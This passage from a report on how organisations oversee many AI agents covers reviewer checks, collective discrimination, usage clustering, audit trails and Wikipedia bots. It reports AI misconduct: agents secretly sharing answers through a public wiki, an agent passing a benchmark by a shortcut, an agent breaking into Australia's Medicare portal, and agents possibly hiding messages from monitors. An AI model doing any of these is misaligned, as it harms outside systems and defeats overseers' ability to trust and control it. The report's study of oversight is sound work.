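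*Linking each claim to the raw record* lets software check that a quoted passage exists, which would catch many invented details with almost no effort. The link should also open the surrounding records, because a genuine quotation can mislead without its context. Readers cannot tell from the links what the AI reviewer left out.

| Error | Person rereads a random case | Different model | Link to the raw record |
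|---|---|---|---|
| The AI reviewer invents a detail | Catches it if the case is in the sample | Usually catches it | Catches it if the claim needs a quotation |
| It misses a rare violation | Rarely catches it | Catches it if the models' errors differ | No help |
| It accepts an agent's excuse | May catch it, especially before reading the summary | May accept the same excuse | Helps if someone reads the context |
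| The rule it applies is badly written | May notice | Probably applies the same rule | No help |
| The record is false or incomplete | Usually no help | Usually no help | No help |

All three checks depend on the same record. If an agent falsified it, or the software never captured the action, a careful person and two good models could all agree on the wrong answer. Tamper-evident storage would not help, so the firm still needs to compare its records with an independent source. The firm could adapt the investigators' method by taking 100 random emails a month from its mail gateway and tracing each to the agent that sent it.

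## Finding harms that no single record shows

An AI reviewer that reads every case still judges each one separately. Some violations appear only in the totals across many cases, and others only in the link between one agent's action and another's. To find either kind, a firm has to combine the records.

### How compliant steps add up to a violation

Suppose four agents process loan applications in turn. The first checks documents, the second looks for fraud, the third scores credit risk and the fourth decides whether to make an offer. Two groups, A and B, apply, with 10,000 people in each. Each agent passes 80% of the group A applicants who reach it and 72% of those from group B, so group B's pass rate at each agent is 90% of group A's.

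| After stage | Group A remaining | Group B remaining | Ratio at this stage | Ratio so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: documents | 8,000 | 7,200 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2: fraud | 6,400 | 5,184 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 3: credit risk | 5,120 | 3,732 | 0.90 | 0.729 |
| 4: offer | 4,096 | 2,687 | 0.90 | 0.656 |

Under the *four-fifths test*, a rule of thumb from US guidance on hiring, a group's selection rate is a sign of possible discrimination if it is below 80% of the most successful group's rate. Each of the four agents passes with a ratio of 0.9, but the process as a whole fails because the ratios multiply to 0.9⁴ = 0.656.

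Reading the records more carefully would not reveal this. Each refusal may have a sensible reason, and each agent's owner can truthfully report a ratio above 0.8. No owner could fix the problem alone. If one agent passed both groups at the same rate, the overall ratio would rise only to 0.729. For the overall ratio to reach 0.8, every agent would need a ratio of about 0.946. The firm therefore needs someone responsible for the final result, as well as an owner for each agent.

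Limits on money and data can fail in the same way. If payments above $1,000 need approval, three agents can each pay the same supplier $900 without asking anyone. One agent might be allowed to read salaries and write to a shared folder, while another is allowed to read that folder and email outsiders. Each agent's permissions look reasonable, but together they let the agents leak salaries.

### Collective discrimination in a simulated lender

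Three researchers at the Spanish bank Santander study this problem in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026). Their model has two groups of applicants who are equally creditworthy. People in one group have *thin files*, meaning short credit histories, so the lender's estimates for them are less certain. Each agent marks applicants down for uncertainty:

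score = estimate − λ × uncertainty + random error

Here λ is the agent's level of caution. Suppose λ is 0.3 and two applicants both have an estimate of 0.5, with uncertainties of 0.30 and 0.65. Ignoring the random error, they score 0.41 and 0.305, so with a cut-off of 0.35 the agent accepts the first and rejects the second. The agent's own fairness check tests only whether applicants with the same score get the same decision, so it always passes.

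The researchers simulated 200 such agents, which grew more cautious in response to a shared signal about the lender's losses. The gap between the groups' approval rates widened from 5 to 41 percentage points, even though no agent failed its own check. The researchers then added a monitor that reduced the authority of a tenth of the agents and applied a correction whenever the gap exceeded five points. The gap then stayed at about 5.2 points.

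This shows that such a failure is possible, but not how common it is. The agents are simple formulas, not language models. Their caution is set to rise at almost every step, so a widening gap is built in. The monitor also measures the exact gap without delay, which no real lender could do.

The simulated harm is also easier to find than the one in the four-stage example. Every simulated agent approves fewer people with thin files, so comparing a single agent's approval rates by group would have exposed the problem. The agents passed because their check was weaker than that comparison. In the four-stage example, each agent passes even when someone compares its approval rates by group.

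De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues propose nine controls as a minimum:

- a register of agents and their owners;
- a table of what each agent may do;
- a map of how agents depend on one another;
- operating rules that include limits on collective outcomes;
- monitors for outcomes across all agents;
- logs of tool calls, delegated decisions and shared data;
- a graduated response, from closer monitoring to shutdown;
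- a process for turning incidents into rule changes;
- regular exercises that keep staff able to judge cases themselves.

The dependency map, the collective limits and the monitors address this problem most directly. Nobody has tested the full set of controls in a working bank, and the paper acknowledges that an institution could produce all the paperwork without governing anything. It also proposes measuring the controls' side effects, including agents restrained by mistake and delays for customers.

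### Joining, mapping and comparing records

A firm can combine its records in at least four ways, each of which depends on different fields.

| Method | What the records need | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Join by case or person | The same identifier at every stage | One person with two identifiers; harm spread over unrelated people |
| Map who contacted whom | Sender and recipient of each message; every use of shared data | Contact outside recorded channels |
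| Compare with past behaviour | Stable categories of action, with dates | Harm that was there from the start |
| Group similar interactions | Text of the request or action, and the account | Small groups and rare events |

*Joining records* would reveal the lending problem if all four agents used the same application number. The joined data must include people who dropped out early, because the credit-risk agent's log covers only the 6,400 and 5,184 applicants who reached it. The firm also needs to know each applicant's group, though privacy rules may limit this, and it needs enough cases. With 50 applicants from each group, a gap like the one in the table could easily be chance, but with 1,000 from each it almost certainly would not be.

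In a *graph*, agents, people, files and tools are points, and a line joins two points if one contacted or used the other. Among 10,000 agents there are almost 50 million possible pairs, so software has to search for particular patterns, such as a path from salary data to an outside address. A path shows only that a leak was possible. If most agents share a few folders, nearly everything will be connected to everything else, and an investigator will need the contents of the files to find out what information actually moved.

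A graph built only from messages would have shown nothing in the Santander simulation, because those agents never contacted one another. The researchers' dependency map therefore also includes shared models, shared data and common feedback signals. No map can include channels that the firm does not record, such as the message board in the Hugging Face incident. Reid and colleagues also warn that agents might hide messages inside ordinary-looking text. The graph would then show the contact but not its purpose.

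*Comparison with past behaviour* can use a statistic that de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues call M₂:

M₂ = 1 − D ÷ ln 2

D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. It is 0 when they are identical and ln 2 when they do not overlap, so M₂ runs from 1 down to 0. Suppose a firm's agents normally send 70% of their emails directly, ask a person about 20% and abandon 10%. One week they send 85%, ask about 5% and still abandon 10%. M₂ falls only to 0.96, even though the agents are asking a quarter as often. The firm would have to learn how much the score normally varies before it could choose a useful alarm threshold.

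In a second simulation, M₂ gave a median warning of 65 steps before a violation became observable, compared with 12 for a monitor that counted only prohibited actions. The researchers designed the simulation so that the mix of harmless actions changed first, which only M₂ of the two monitors can detect. In an office, a new product or a busy season could also change the mix. M₂ would also miss agents that still asked about 20% of emails but no longer asked about the risky ones.

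### Clustering interactions without showing them

The first three methods work best when a firm knows what to look for. *Clustering* groups similar interactions and lets an analyst look through the groups for something unexpected. Anthropic built a system of this kind to study how people use its Claude models, described in *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). It works in five steps:

1. A model summarises each conversation, for example by stating its topic, and leaves out private details.
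2. Software converts the summaries into lists of numbers that place similar meanings close together, then divides them into clusters.
3. The system discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts, and a model writes a title and description for each of the others.
4. A model checks the descriptions and removes any cluster that still reveals private information.
5. The system arranges the clusters from broad to narrow, and analysts explore them on a map.

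Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew. It recovered those topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. At that rate, the hypothetical firm could cluster its 417,000 daily cases for about $200, but agents' records may be much longer than chats, which would raise the cost.

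Clio found a network of automated accounts using similar prompts to write spam meant to rank highly in search engines. Anthropic reports that no individual conversation broke its rules. Miles McCain, one of Clio's developers, said in Platformer's *How Claude uses AI to identify new threats* that generating keywords for a blog is fine, but that the abuse became clear only across many accounts.

Anthropic could ban the network because it also runs a version of Clio for safety work. According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data*, results from that version can be traced to individual accounts, and only a few authorised staff may see them. A firm would need a similar link between clusters and records to investigate the problems it finds.

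The minimum cluster size protects privacy but hides small groups. If three agents colluded, their records would either be discarded as too small a cluster or blend into a larger one. Clustering by topic would also miss the lending problem, because refused applications from both groups would look alike.

A minimum cluster size does not guarantee privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes an attack designed to extract private information from the summaries that Clio-style systems produce.

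Anthropic has since let outsiders use a later version of the system, Anthropic Insights. *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes a pilot with teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR. Each team wrote questions for Claude to answer about roughly 250,000 conversations and received only counts and descriptions of clusters. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London then spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results. They identified none, but linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. In response, Anthropic plans to raise the minimum cluster size substantially, which will make small groups even harder to find.

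The same document warns that a badly worded question can lead Claude to report problems that do not exist. If researchers ask what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will find something to criticise in all of them, and the resulting clusters will exaggerate how often things go wrong. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected the wording had produced misleading clusters. A firm should therefore allow "nothing notable" as an answer, and should read some of the underlying records before acting on a cluster's title.

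### Linking orders across US markets

Joining records is much harder when they belong to different organisations. The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) joins records of orders to buy and sell US shares and options from all the exchanges and the brokers that use them.

The audit trail originated in the "flash crash" of May 2010, when US share indices temporarily lost nearly $1 trillion within minutes, according to CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool*. Gensler (2023), then chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), recalled that regulators had no consolidated order data readily available during the crash. Three weeks after the crash, the SEC proposed Rule 613, which it adopted in 2012. The rule required the exchanges and FINRA, the industry body that regulates brokers, to build a common audit trail. They reported that it was fully working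 in July 2024.

Regulators already had several narrower sources of trading data. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) explains that the main system for requesting data from brokers contains completed trades but not orders, changes or cancellations. This matters for *spoofing*, in which a trader places orders they intend to cancel, to give others a false impression of demand. Placing and cancelling orders are both legal, so an investigator can recognise spoofing only by seeing the orders, the cancellations and the trader's real trades together.

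Suppose a customer's order goes from one broker to a second and then to an exchange. Each gives the order its own identifier and reports what it received or sent on. The CAT matches these identifiers at each handoff and gives the whole chain a single number. Firms must report by 8 a.m. the next day. They receive a list of errors by noon and must send corrections by the third day. Regulators get the corrected, linked records on the sixth day.

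The CAT can also link one customer's records across brokers without storing a social security number. The broker converts the number into a code, and a separate system converts that code into a customer identifier. The method is less reliable for foreign customers, who may get several identifiers if they have used different identity documents.

Linking structured records costs little per record, even when the total bill is large. In 2024 the CAT took in 154 trillion events, or about 611 billion per trading day, compared with the 58 billion records a day projected in the 2016 plan. The SEC had estimated running costs of about $55.8 million a year, but the original 2025 budget was more than $248 million. Cuts brought the 2026 budget down to about $156 million, which is roughly $1 per million events at the 2024 volume, not counting what brokers and exchanges spend on reporting.

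The SEC has cited CAT data in prosecuting an alleged $47 million front-running scheme, CNA reports. Front-running means trading ahead of someone else's large order to profit from its effect on the price. With older systems, regulators had to piece together a cross-market trail from several sources, which was slow and error-prone. But one case doesn't show how often the CAT reveals violations that those systems would have missed.

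#### Disputes over data and money

The original plan called for customers' names, addresses, birth dates and social security numbers. Critics considered this invasive, and Peirce (2026), in *Statement by Commissioner Peirce on the Costs, Risks, and Privacy Concerns*, also objected to the system's cost and security risks. The SEC let the exchanges stop collecting social security numbers, birth dates and account numbers in 2020, and the names and addresses of US individuals in 2025. In January 2026 it ended all collection of customer details. Regulators can still follow an anonymous customer across markets, but they have to ask a broker for the name. A firm could set up its own records the same way, so that analysts see patterns and only an authorised investigator learns whose they are.

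The exchanges and brokers also fought over who should pay. Brokers had no vote on the committee that ran the CAT, and FINRA complained that four groups of exchanges held 21 of the 27 votes. *It’s Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, from the brokers' trade group SIFMA, blames flaws in funding and governance for insular decision-making and large cost overruns. In July 2025 an appeals court struck down the funding model, mainly because the SEC had not justified letting exchanges pass their share on to brokers, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*. A temporary model now splits the cost equally among the exchange or other self-regulatory body, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker.

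In March 2026 the SEC allowed the exchanges to delete data more than three years old and do less linking. On 20 November it announced a proposal to repeal Rule 613 and take direct control of the CAT, with money from Congress. Brokers and exchanges would report substantially the same information as before. National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* reports that the SEC still considers the system necessary but found it hard to administer with 29 owners. Customers would probably still bear much of the cost through fees. The public has 60 days to comment after the proposal appears in the Federal Register, so the existing rules remain in force for now.

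#### What the linking required

The technical requirements were identifiers that match at every handoff, synchronised clocks, reports from both sender and recipient, and deadlines for correcting errors. A common format would have helped too. The CAT accepts several, and SEC staff say this makes the data harder to process and interpret.

Authority and money were at least as difficult. The SEC could compel competing firms to report, but a complete system still took 12 years from the rule's adoption. Companies whose agents deal with one another usually have no such authority above them. Reid and colleagues point out that failures can then arise between agents, where no single organisation's controls apply. A firm can at least require its own departments to use one task identifier, and contractually require suppliers to use it and keep matching records.

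### What public wikis revealed to strangers

In 2026, outside investigators discovered that AI agents had been communicating through public wikis. The investigators' website, collusion.wiki, presents about 18,000 posts, most of them on a little-used German wiki. The agents had timed research tasks and were supposed to be able to read the web but not write to it. They used the wiki to share answers and help each other in other ways.

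A single post, such as a figure for tobacco use in 1990, looks harmless. The posts amounted to cheating because many agents received the same questions and could copy what others had already worked out. The change in activity was also easy to see, since the wiki had received 20 edits in a decade and then received about 13,000 in the seven days from 16 June.

The investigators had no access to the agents or their instructions, but the wikis' public logs told them a lot:

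- *Page histories* let them restore most of the pages that a site administrator had deleted.
- *Names* let them count more than 3,700 self-chosen identities, many containing "OpenAI" or a similar label.
- *Times* showed when the agents moved from posting links to addressing one another directly.
- *Internet addresses* traced 98.5% of about 17,000 edits to Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI uses. OpenAI's tool for fetching web pages usually read the same pages within minutes.

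The logs also recorded visits from 13 addresses registered to OpenAI, starting on 21 June. The agents' posts stopped abruptly the next day, apart from some on 1 and 2 July. The investigators infer that OpenAI employees found the activity and intervened.

The investigators' conclusion that these were OpenAI's internal agents is convincing because the names, the cloud addresses, the page-fetching tool and the timing of the visits all point to OpenAI. Some of this evidence is weak by itself, since anyone can choose a name containing "OpenAI" and many companies rent Microsoft's computers.

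The investigators also could not tell from the logs whether the tasks were part of training or testing. They could not read the agents' private reasoning, which would be much better evidence of what the agents were trying to do. A few deleted pages are lost because the wikis did not save very short edits. The investigators believe that these agents were separate from those that attacked Hugging Face, and they note that OpenAI's and METR's final reports on that attack do not explicitly mention the wiki.

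OpenAI would have had the agents' instructions and reasoning, which the outsiders lacked, but one agent's log may not show that thousands of others are writing to the same page. A firm could look for such a pattern by recording, at a point on its network that agents cannot alter, which outside sites each agent sends data to. Thousands of agents contacting one obscure website would then stand out, even if each request looked routine.

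## Dividing oversight among many people

In the hypothetical firm, each operator knows what their own agents are supposed to do, but none of them would notice thousands of agents writing to the same website. A central team could notice, but its reviewers may not know enough about each department's work to recognise a bad result. The firm has to decide who examines which records, who can stop an agent, and who checks the people in each of these roles.

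### Five structures

| Structure | Who sees what | Who can stop an agent | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators oversee their own agents | Each operator sees their own agents' records | The operator | Operators want the task finished, and nobody compares agents |
| Central review team | The team sees samples and flags from the whole firm | The team, if the firm gives it that power | Reviewers don't know the work, and the queue grows |
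| Tiers with escalation | The lowest tier sees most cases, and higher tiers see what it passes up | Each tier, within set limits | Higher tiers never see what the lowest one misses |
| Business, risk and audit functions | Managers see daily work, risk staff compare departments, auditors inspect both | Managers, and sometimes risk staff | Each function relies on the others |
| Open review | Anyone in the firm can see any record | A few people, after anyone objects | Some records attract attention and others get none |

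A firm can combine these structures. Operators can act fastest, but they also benefit when a shortcut finishes their work early. Central reviewers have no such incentive, but they may not recognise the shortcut.

Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, describe how hard it can be to recognize a problem. For the research institute Data & Society, they observed a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents on routine research tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The laboratory normally calculates an average for each fly and then averages across the flies. The agent instead used one fly's data to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer fell within the permitted range and the agent passed. The team found the problem only when it reconstructed how the agent had reached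 its answer.

The lead researcher also described a subtler error. Python counts from zero and MATLAB, another programming language, counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The code still runs and the graph still looks plausible, but each label describes the wrong moment. To catch mistakes in tasks like this, the researcher looks for signs that only someone in the field would know, such as whether the traces of a walking fly's left and right legs alternate. A central reviewer who checked only permissions and approvals would pass both runs.

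This was one laboratory, where the team's job was to examine the agents and it had a benchmark answer to compare with theirs. Most offices have neither advantage, so they would probably miss more. Passi and Singh recommend dividing oversight among users, teams and the organisation. They say users need clear controls, teams need review practices and routes for escalation, and the organisation needs audits. They have not tested this division, but the fly case supports giving some of the review to people who do the same kind of work as the agent's operator.

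### Passing cases up

In a tiered system, most cases stop at the lowest tier and only the doubtful or serious ones reach an expert. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim et al., 2025) tested this in healthcare with AI reviewers instead of people. The system imitates a hospital's hierarchy of nurse, physician and specialist, and sends each case to a tier according to its complexity. It did better than other single-agent and multi-agent systems on four of five medical safety tests, by up to 8.2%. Removing the lowest tier reduced safety the most, and putting stronger models in the early tiers improved the results. In a separate test, feedback from clinicians raised the system's accuracy at medical triage from 40% to 60%.

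These were benchmark questions, so the results are weak evidence of how tired staff would behave on a ward. But the lowest tier still matters a lot, because the experts above it see only the violations it escalates. Suppose it escalates 60% of violations and the experts recognise 95% of those. The system then catches 57% overall, and perfect experts would raise this only to 60%. If the lowest tier escalated 80%, the same imperfect experts would catch 76%. It is therefore a mistake for a firm to save money by giving the lowest tier to its newest staff and its cheapest model.

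An escalation route needs a trigger, a named recipient, a deadline and a rule for what happens if nobody replies. If the agent was about to take an irreversible action, it should stay paused. Someone who finds what looks like an ongoing leak should be able to stop the agent without waiting for a reply.

### Business, risk and audit

Many large companies divide risk management according to the *three lines model*, which the Institute of Internal Auditors revised in 2020. Business managers do the work and are responsible for its risks. Risk and compliance staff advise and challenge them. Internal auditors check both groups and report to the board. In the hypothetical firm, the sales department would be responsible for its customer agent, a risk team would set the sampling rules and compare departments, and auditors would check the risk team's figures.

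The three lines of defence model can fail even when every role is filled. The UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in 2013 that the model had given banks a misplaced sense of security. The Commission found that the lines had blurred and that staff who brought in revenue had more status than the people meant to challenge them. An agent that saves a department millions could give the department's managers the same advantage over a reviewer who wants to switch it off.

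*AI in financial services* (2026), published by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), gives examples of how financial firms divide oversight of AI. It draws on the regulator's supervision, contact with industry and AI testing programmes. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FCA considers it good practice for senior managers to be accountable for AI in their own areas and responsible for its risks from the design stage. These managers need not be technical experts, but they must understand enough to challenge what they are told. Compliance, risk and audit staff need both the expertise to question a deployment and the authority to intervene.

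Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that the FCA encourages firms to keep inventories of their AI agents. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 80% of the 105 firms that completed a full survey by the FCA and the Bank of England had already deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make. Keeping an inventory takes little time compared with reading records. If confirming each agent's entry, including its owner, its permitted tasks and the people who can stop it, took ten minutes a year, checking the hypothetical firm's 10,000 agents would occupy slightly more than one full-time reviewer.

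Some firms deployed AI tools before setting up governance, and when risks emerged, staff had no clear way to escalate them or challenge decisions, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*. Adding governance later left gaps in accountability. One firm avoided this by having an independent ethics panel examine proposed uses before deployment, The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports. The examples create no new requirements, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) points out, and the regulator has not measured whether firms that follow them have fewer incidents.

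### Separating duties and stopping agents

*Separation of duties* means that no one person controls every step of a risky process. In accounting, for example, the person who approves payments doesn't also keep the books. With agents, a firm can separate four jobs: setting permissions, giving instructions, keeping the log and reviewing it. An engineer who could widen an agent's permissions and edit its log could cause a leak and hide it. If different people do these jobs, doing both takes at least two people.

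Agents create a loophole in the rule that two people must authorize a payment. If one operator runs both the agent that proposes a payment and the agent that approves it, the log shows two accounts, but one person controls both. The software should trace each authorization back to a human and refuse a second one from the same person.

*Two-person approval* applies the same idea to a single action. It protects the firm if one approver is dishonest, careless or deceived, but it takes a lot of reviewer time. The hypothetical firm has about 40,000 irreversible actions a day. If a second person spent 33 seconds on each, the work would take 367 hours a day, and all 50 reviewers together have only 300. The firm should reserve two-person approval for a few kinds of action, such as very large payments and changes to an agent's own permissions.

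*Rotation* exposes problems that a reviewer has missed or concealed. US bank regulators have long recommended that employees in sensitive jobs take two consecutive weeks off each year, so that a colleague has to do their work and may discover anything they are hiding. A firm could swap some of its reviewers between departments for two weeks. Swapping all of them permanently would lose the kind of knowledge that exposed the shortcut with the flies.

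Passi and Singh say that before anything goes wrong, an organisation should name who can halt a process, revoke an agent's credentials, order a rerun, inspect the records, escalate a concern or contest a result before anyone relies on it.

Many more people should be able to stop an agent than to restart one. On Toyota's assembly lines, any worker can pull a cord to report a problem, and the line stops if nobody fixes it in time. A firm could let any operator or reviewer pause any agent, but require the agent's owner and someone from another department to agree before it resumes. Some work would be lost to needless pauses. Stopping an agent halfway through a transfer can also do harm, so engineers have to decide in advance where each kind of task can safely stop.

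### When more reviewers mean less care

People may do less when they know that others share a responsibility. In an experiment by Darley and Latané (1968), students listened over an intercom to someone who seemed to be having a seizure. Of those who believed they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who believed four others were listening. The psychologists called this *diffusion of responsibility*. An emergency among strangers differs greatly from an office review queue, but hospitals provide closer evidence.

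*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook et al., 2021) observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses of medicine in a children's hospital. Hospital policy required a second nurse to check 3,563 of these doses. Only 1% of the required checks were independent, and in 92.5% the second nurse already knew what the first had concluded. The required checks took more than six minutes each on average and were not significantly associated with fewer errors. Errors were less likely when nurses chose to double-check a dose that didn't require it.

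The nurses made too few independent checks for the study to measure how well such checks work. But the study is strong evidence that when a rule requires two people, both will often sign when only one has made a judgement. The voluntary checks may have worked better because nurses chose to check when something worried them, or because those doses differed in other ways.

Suppose one reviewer recognises 70% of violations. Two who work independently and equally carefully would together recognise 91%, since both would miss only 9%. If each read less carefully because they relied on the other, and recognised only 45%, the pair would do no better than one careful reviewer. A second reading also takes time that could go to another record. With 9,000 readings a day, reading 9,000 records once finds about 54% more violations than reading 4,500 records twice, even if both readers stay careful.

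Double reading is therefore useful for confirming a violation before the firm acts against someone, or for checking an action where a mistake would be dangerous, but it is a poor way to search for violations. The second reader should not see the first verdict, and the firm should assign each record to a named person instead of a shared queue. The firm can also give the two readers different questions, such as whether the agent had permission and whether the result makes sense. Planted cases would show whether pairs catch more violations than individuals.

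According to Lewis Silkin, the FCA has similarly warned that manual checks in general can create a false sense of comfort while the underlying problem remains. If reviewers keep finding the same error, changing the agent will usually help more than adding another reviewer.

### Matching the work to the reviewers

*LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviews 122 studies of accountability for applications built on language models and finds that proposals often call for a "human in the loop" without specifying what the person reviews, when, with what information and with what authority to overrule the system. The paper distinguishes *substantive* review, in which someone questions the evidence, from *ceremonial* review, in which someone signs off without doing so. Researchers have rarely measured how often reviewers in real deployments overrule a system.

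Chaturvedi and colleagues propose the Layered Accountability Architecture Framework (LAAF) as a remedy. Its four layers cover the model, the application around it, human review, and governance with redress, and each has a named party accountable for it. Their priorities for future work include a simple test of whether a review plan is realistic. An organisation would set criteria for which outputs need which kind of review, then compare the projected volume with its reviewers' stated capacity. They mention this test in a single clause without working out a method, but the hypothetical firm can serve as an example.

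| Daily work | Volume | Time each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags that survive an AI recheck | 2,400 | 2 minutes | 80 |
| Random records | 1,000 | 2 minutes | 33 |
| Second reading of reported violations | 284 | 13 minutes | 62 |
| Cases that operators escalate, one a week each | 400 | 13 minutes | 87 |
| Total | | | 262 |

The 50 reviewers have 300 hours a day, which is enough for the plan but leaves little slack. If operators escalated two cases a week instead of one, the total would rise to about 348 hours a day, and the firm would need eight more reviewers. Without them, the existing reviewers would read faster, and the log would still record every case as reviewed.

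A firm should therefore state its oversight capacity as the number of records its people can review while still catching problems at a rate the firm has measured. When the projected volume exceeds that number, a manager should have to choose openly among hiring more people, narrowing what agents may do, and accepting that some records will go unread. This rule would also give auditors something definite to check.

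The framework assumes that a person reviews each output before anyone acts on it, but Chaturvedi and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may finish acting before anyone can review its work. They suggest replacing output review with advance authorisation and *action budgets*, and adding the ability to interrupt agents and reverse their actions. An action budget could limit an agent's activity to what people can review. For example, if a department's reviewers can handle 50 contract changes a day, the software would block any more that day.

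### Agents that cross company boundaries

A company's authority over the system shrinks as its agents start to deal with outsiders. Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers of governance. Under *singular* governance, one organisation controls every agent and can change or stop any of them. Under *federated* governance, several organisations put agents into a shared environment with agreed rules, such as a marketplace, and none can control the whole. In *open* environments, such as the public internet, agents interact without a common authority.

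The same structure works differently in each tier. A central team can stop any agent inside its own firm. In a marketplace, it can withdraw its own agent and complain to the operator about someone else's, so the members need to agree beforehand on who may suspend an agent and how quickly. On the open internet, it can do little except restrict its own agents. Chaturvedi and colleagues find a similar limit even inside a firm's own systems, because the firm can't give orders to its model supplier. It has to rely on its contract or regulation, or switch to another supplier.

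### How Wikipedia oversees editors and bots

Wikipedia is the best-documented case of many people and automated accounts working in one place with a public record of every change. It resembles Reid and colleagues' federated tier, since independent volunteers run bots on a shared site under common rules. The bots have mostly been simple programs that fix links, add dates or remove vandalism. The English-language edition receives around five million edits a month, which is about the number of records the hypothetical firm produces in a day.

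Before running a bot, its operator posts a public request that describes the task, how often the bot will edit and how closely a person will supervise it. Members of the Bot Approvals Group, a small body of experienced volunteers, discuss the request and usually allow a short trial. They then examine the trial edits before approving the task. Each different task needs its own request. The bot edits from its own account, and its operator must answer questions and repair any damage. An administrator can block a malfunctioning bot immediately, without asking the group.

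Every edit to English Wikipedia appears in a public feed. Some volunteers watch the feed for vandalism, and others keep watchlists of pages they care about. Separate patrollers check new articles, which search engines generally cannot list until someone has reviewed them or 90 days have passed. The feed hides approved bots' edits by default, so a bot's edits get less attention once it is approved.

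ClueBot NG, a bot that has run since 2010, scores new Wikipedia edits for vandalism and reverses those that score high enough, often within seconds. Its developers set the threshold so that it wrongly reverses about 0.1% of good edits and catches about 40% of vandalism. In 2015 the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, introduced ORES, a service that estimates how likely an edit is to be damaging. Patrolling tools can use such scores to list the most suspicious edits first, and a person then decides what to do.

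ClueBot NG broke down four times in early 2011, and *When the Levee Breaks* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2013) used these outages to measure what it contributed. Bad edits took almost twice as long to reverse while it was down. People and other tools eventually reversed the edits it would have caught, but much later. This is unusually good evidence that layers of review can cover for one another, because it comes from real failures. Such backup depends on bad edits staying available for someone to find and undo.

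Tsvetkova and colleagues (2017), in *Even good bots fight*, counted how often bots reversed each other's edits between 2001 and 2010. On the English Wikipedia, the average was 105 times per bot, compared with three times per human editor. Geiger and Halfaker re-examined such reversals the same year and found that real conflicts were rare. Most reversals were routine maintenance, such as two bots updating the same link in turn as a page moved. An organisation that counted reversals in its agents' logs could also mistake routine maintenance for conflict unless someone read a sample of them.

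Disputes between bots and people are often about what the bot should be doing. In 2006, a program called HagermanBot began adding signatures to comments that editors had left unsigned. It worked as approved, but some editors objected to a bot correcting them. The eventual compromise let people opt out. ClueBot NG generally doesn't reverse the same person's edits to the same page more than once a day, so a person who disagrees with it can restore the edit and leave other editors to judge.

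In August 2025, editors of the English Wikipedia allowed administrators to delete an article without the usual discussion if it has clear signs that a language model wrote it and nobody checked it. Such signs include sources that don't exist and text addressed to the person who prompted the model. In March 2026, editors prohibited using language models to write or rewrite articles, with narrow exceptions such as basic copyediting of one's own text. The older bot policy also covers AI agents that edit by themselves, so an operator can't avoid its approval process by calling a bot an agent. These rules protect volunteers' time, since a model can write an article in seconds and a person may need an hour to check its sources.

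Open review has missed serious abuse. On the Chinese Wikipedia, one editor spent about a decade writing more than 200 articles of invented medieval Russian history, with false references, before a reader exposed them in 2022. Anyone could have checked the articles, but few readers knew the subject. Fast review has also done harm. *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker et al., 2013) found that Wikipedia's quality-control tools increasingly rejected newcomers' well-meant edits, which helped drive new editors away.

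A company could copy Wikipedia's approval by task, trial periods, separate accounts and quick block, but other parts would be much harder to reproduce. An editor can undo a bad edit with one click, but a company can't undo an email that a customer has already read. A Wikipedia edit is also its own record, so patrollers don't have to wonder whether something is missing from the log. And millions of outsiders read Wikipedia, while confidentiality limits a company's reviewers to its own staff and a few auditors.

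Employees also lack the independence of volunteers. A Wikipedia patroller can reverse a stranger's edit without risking a salary, but an employee who pauses a director's favourite agent may later need that director's support for a promotion. If the firm wants its staff to use their power to halt agents, reviewers should report to someone outside the department whose agents they review.

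## Who may see the records and what must follow

A reviewer who reports to another department still works for the firm. If an agent harms an outsider, the firm can choose what to disclose unless someone outside it can obtain the records, ask questions and impose consequences. Bovens's definition of accountability requires all three, and most were missing when an agent broke into an Australian government website in 2026.

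### The Medicare portal breach

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into a website for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Its task was to research medical spending, and it had already failed to get non-public data from another agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released in parliament. The agent read parts of the site's program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

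| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks in | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, open the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
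| 19 September | The prime minister's office has been told | 92 |

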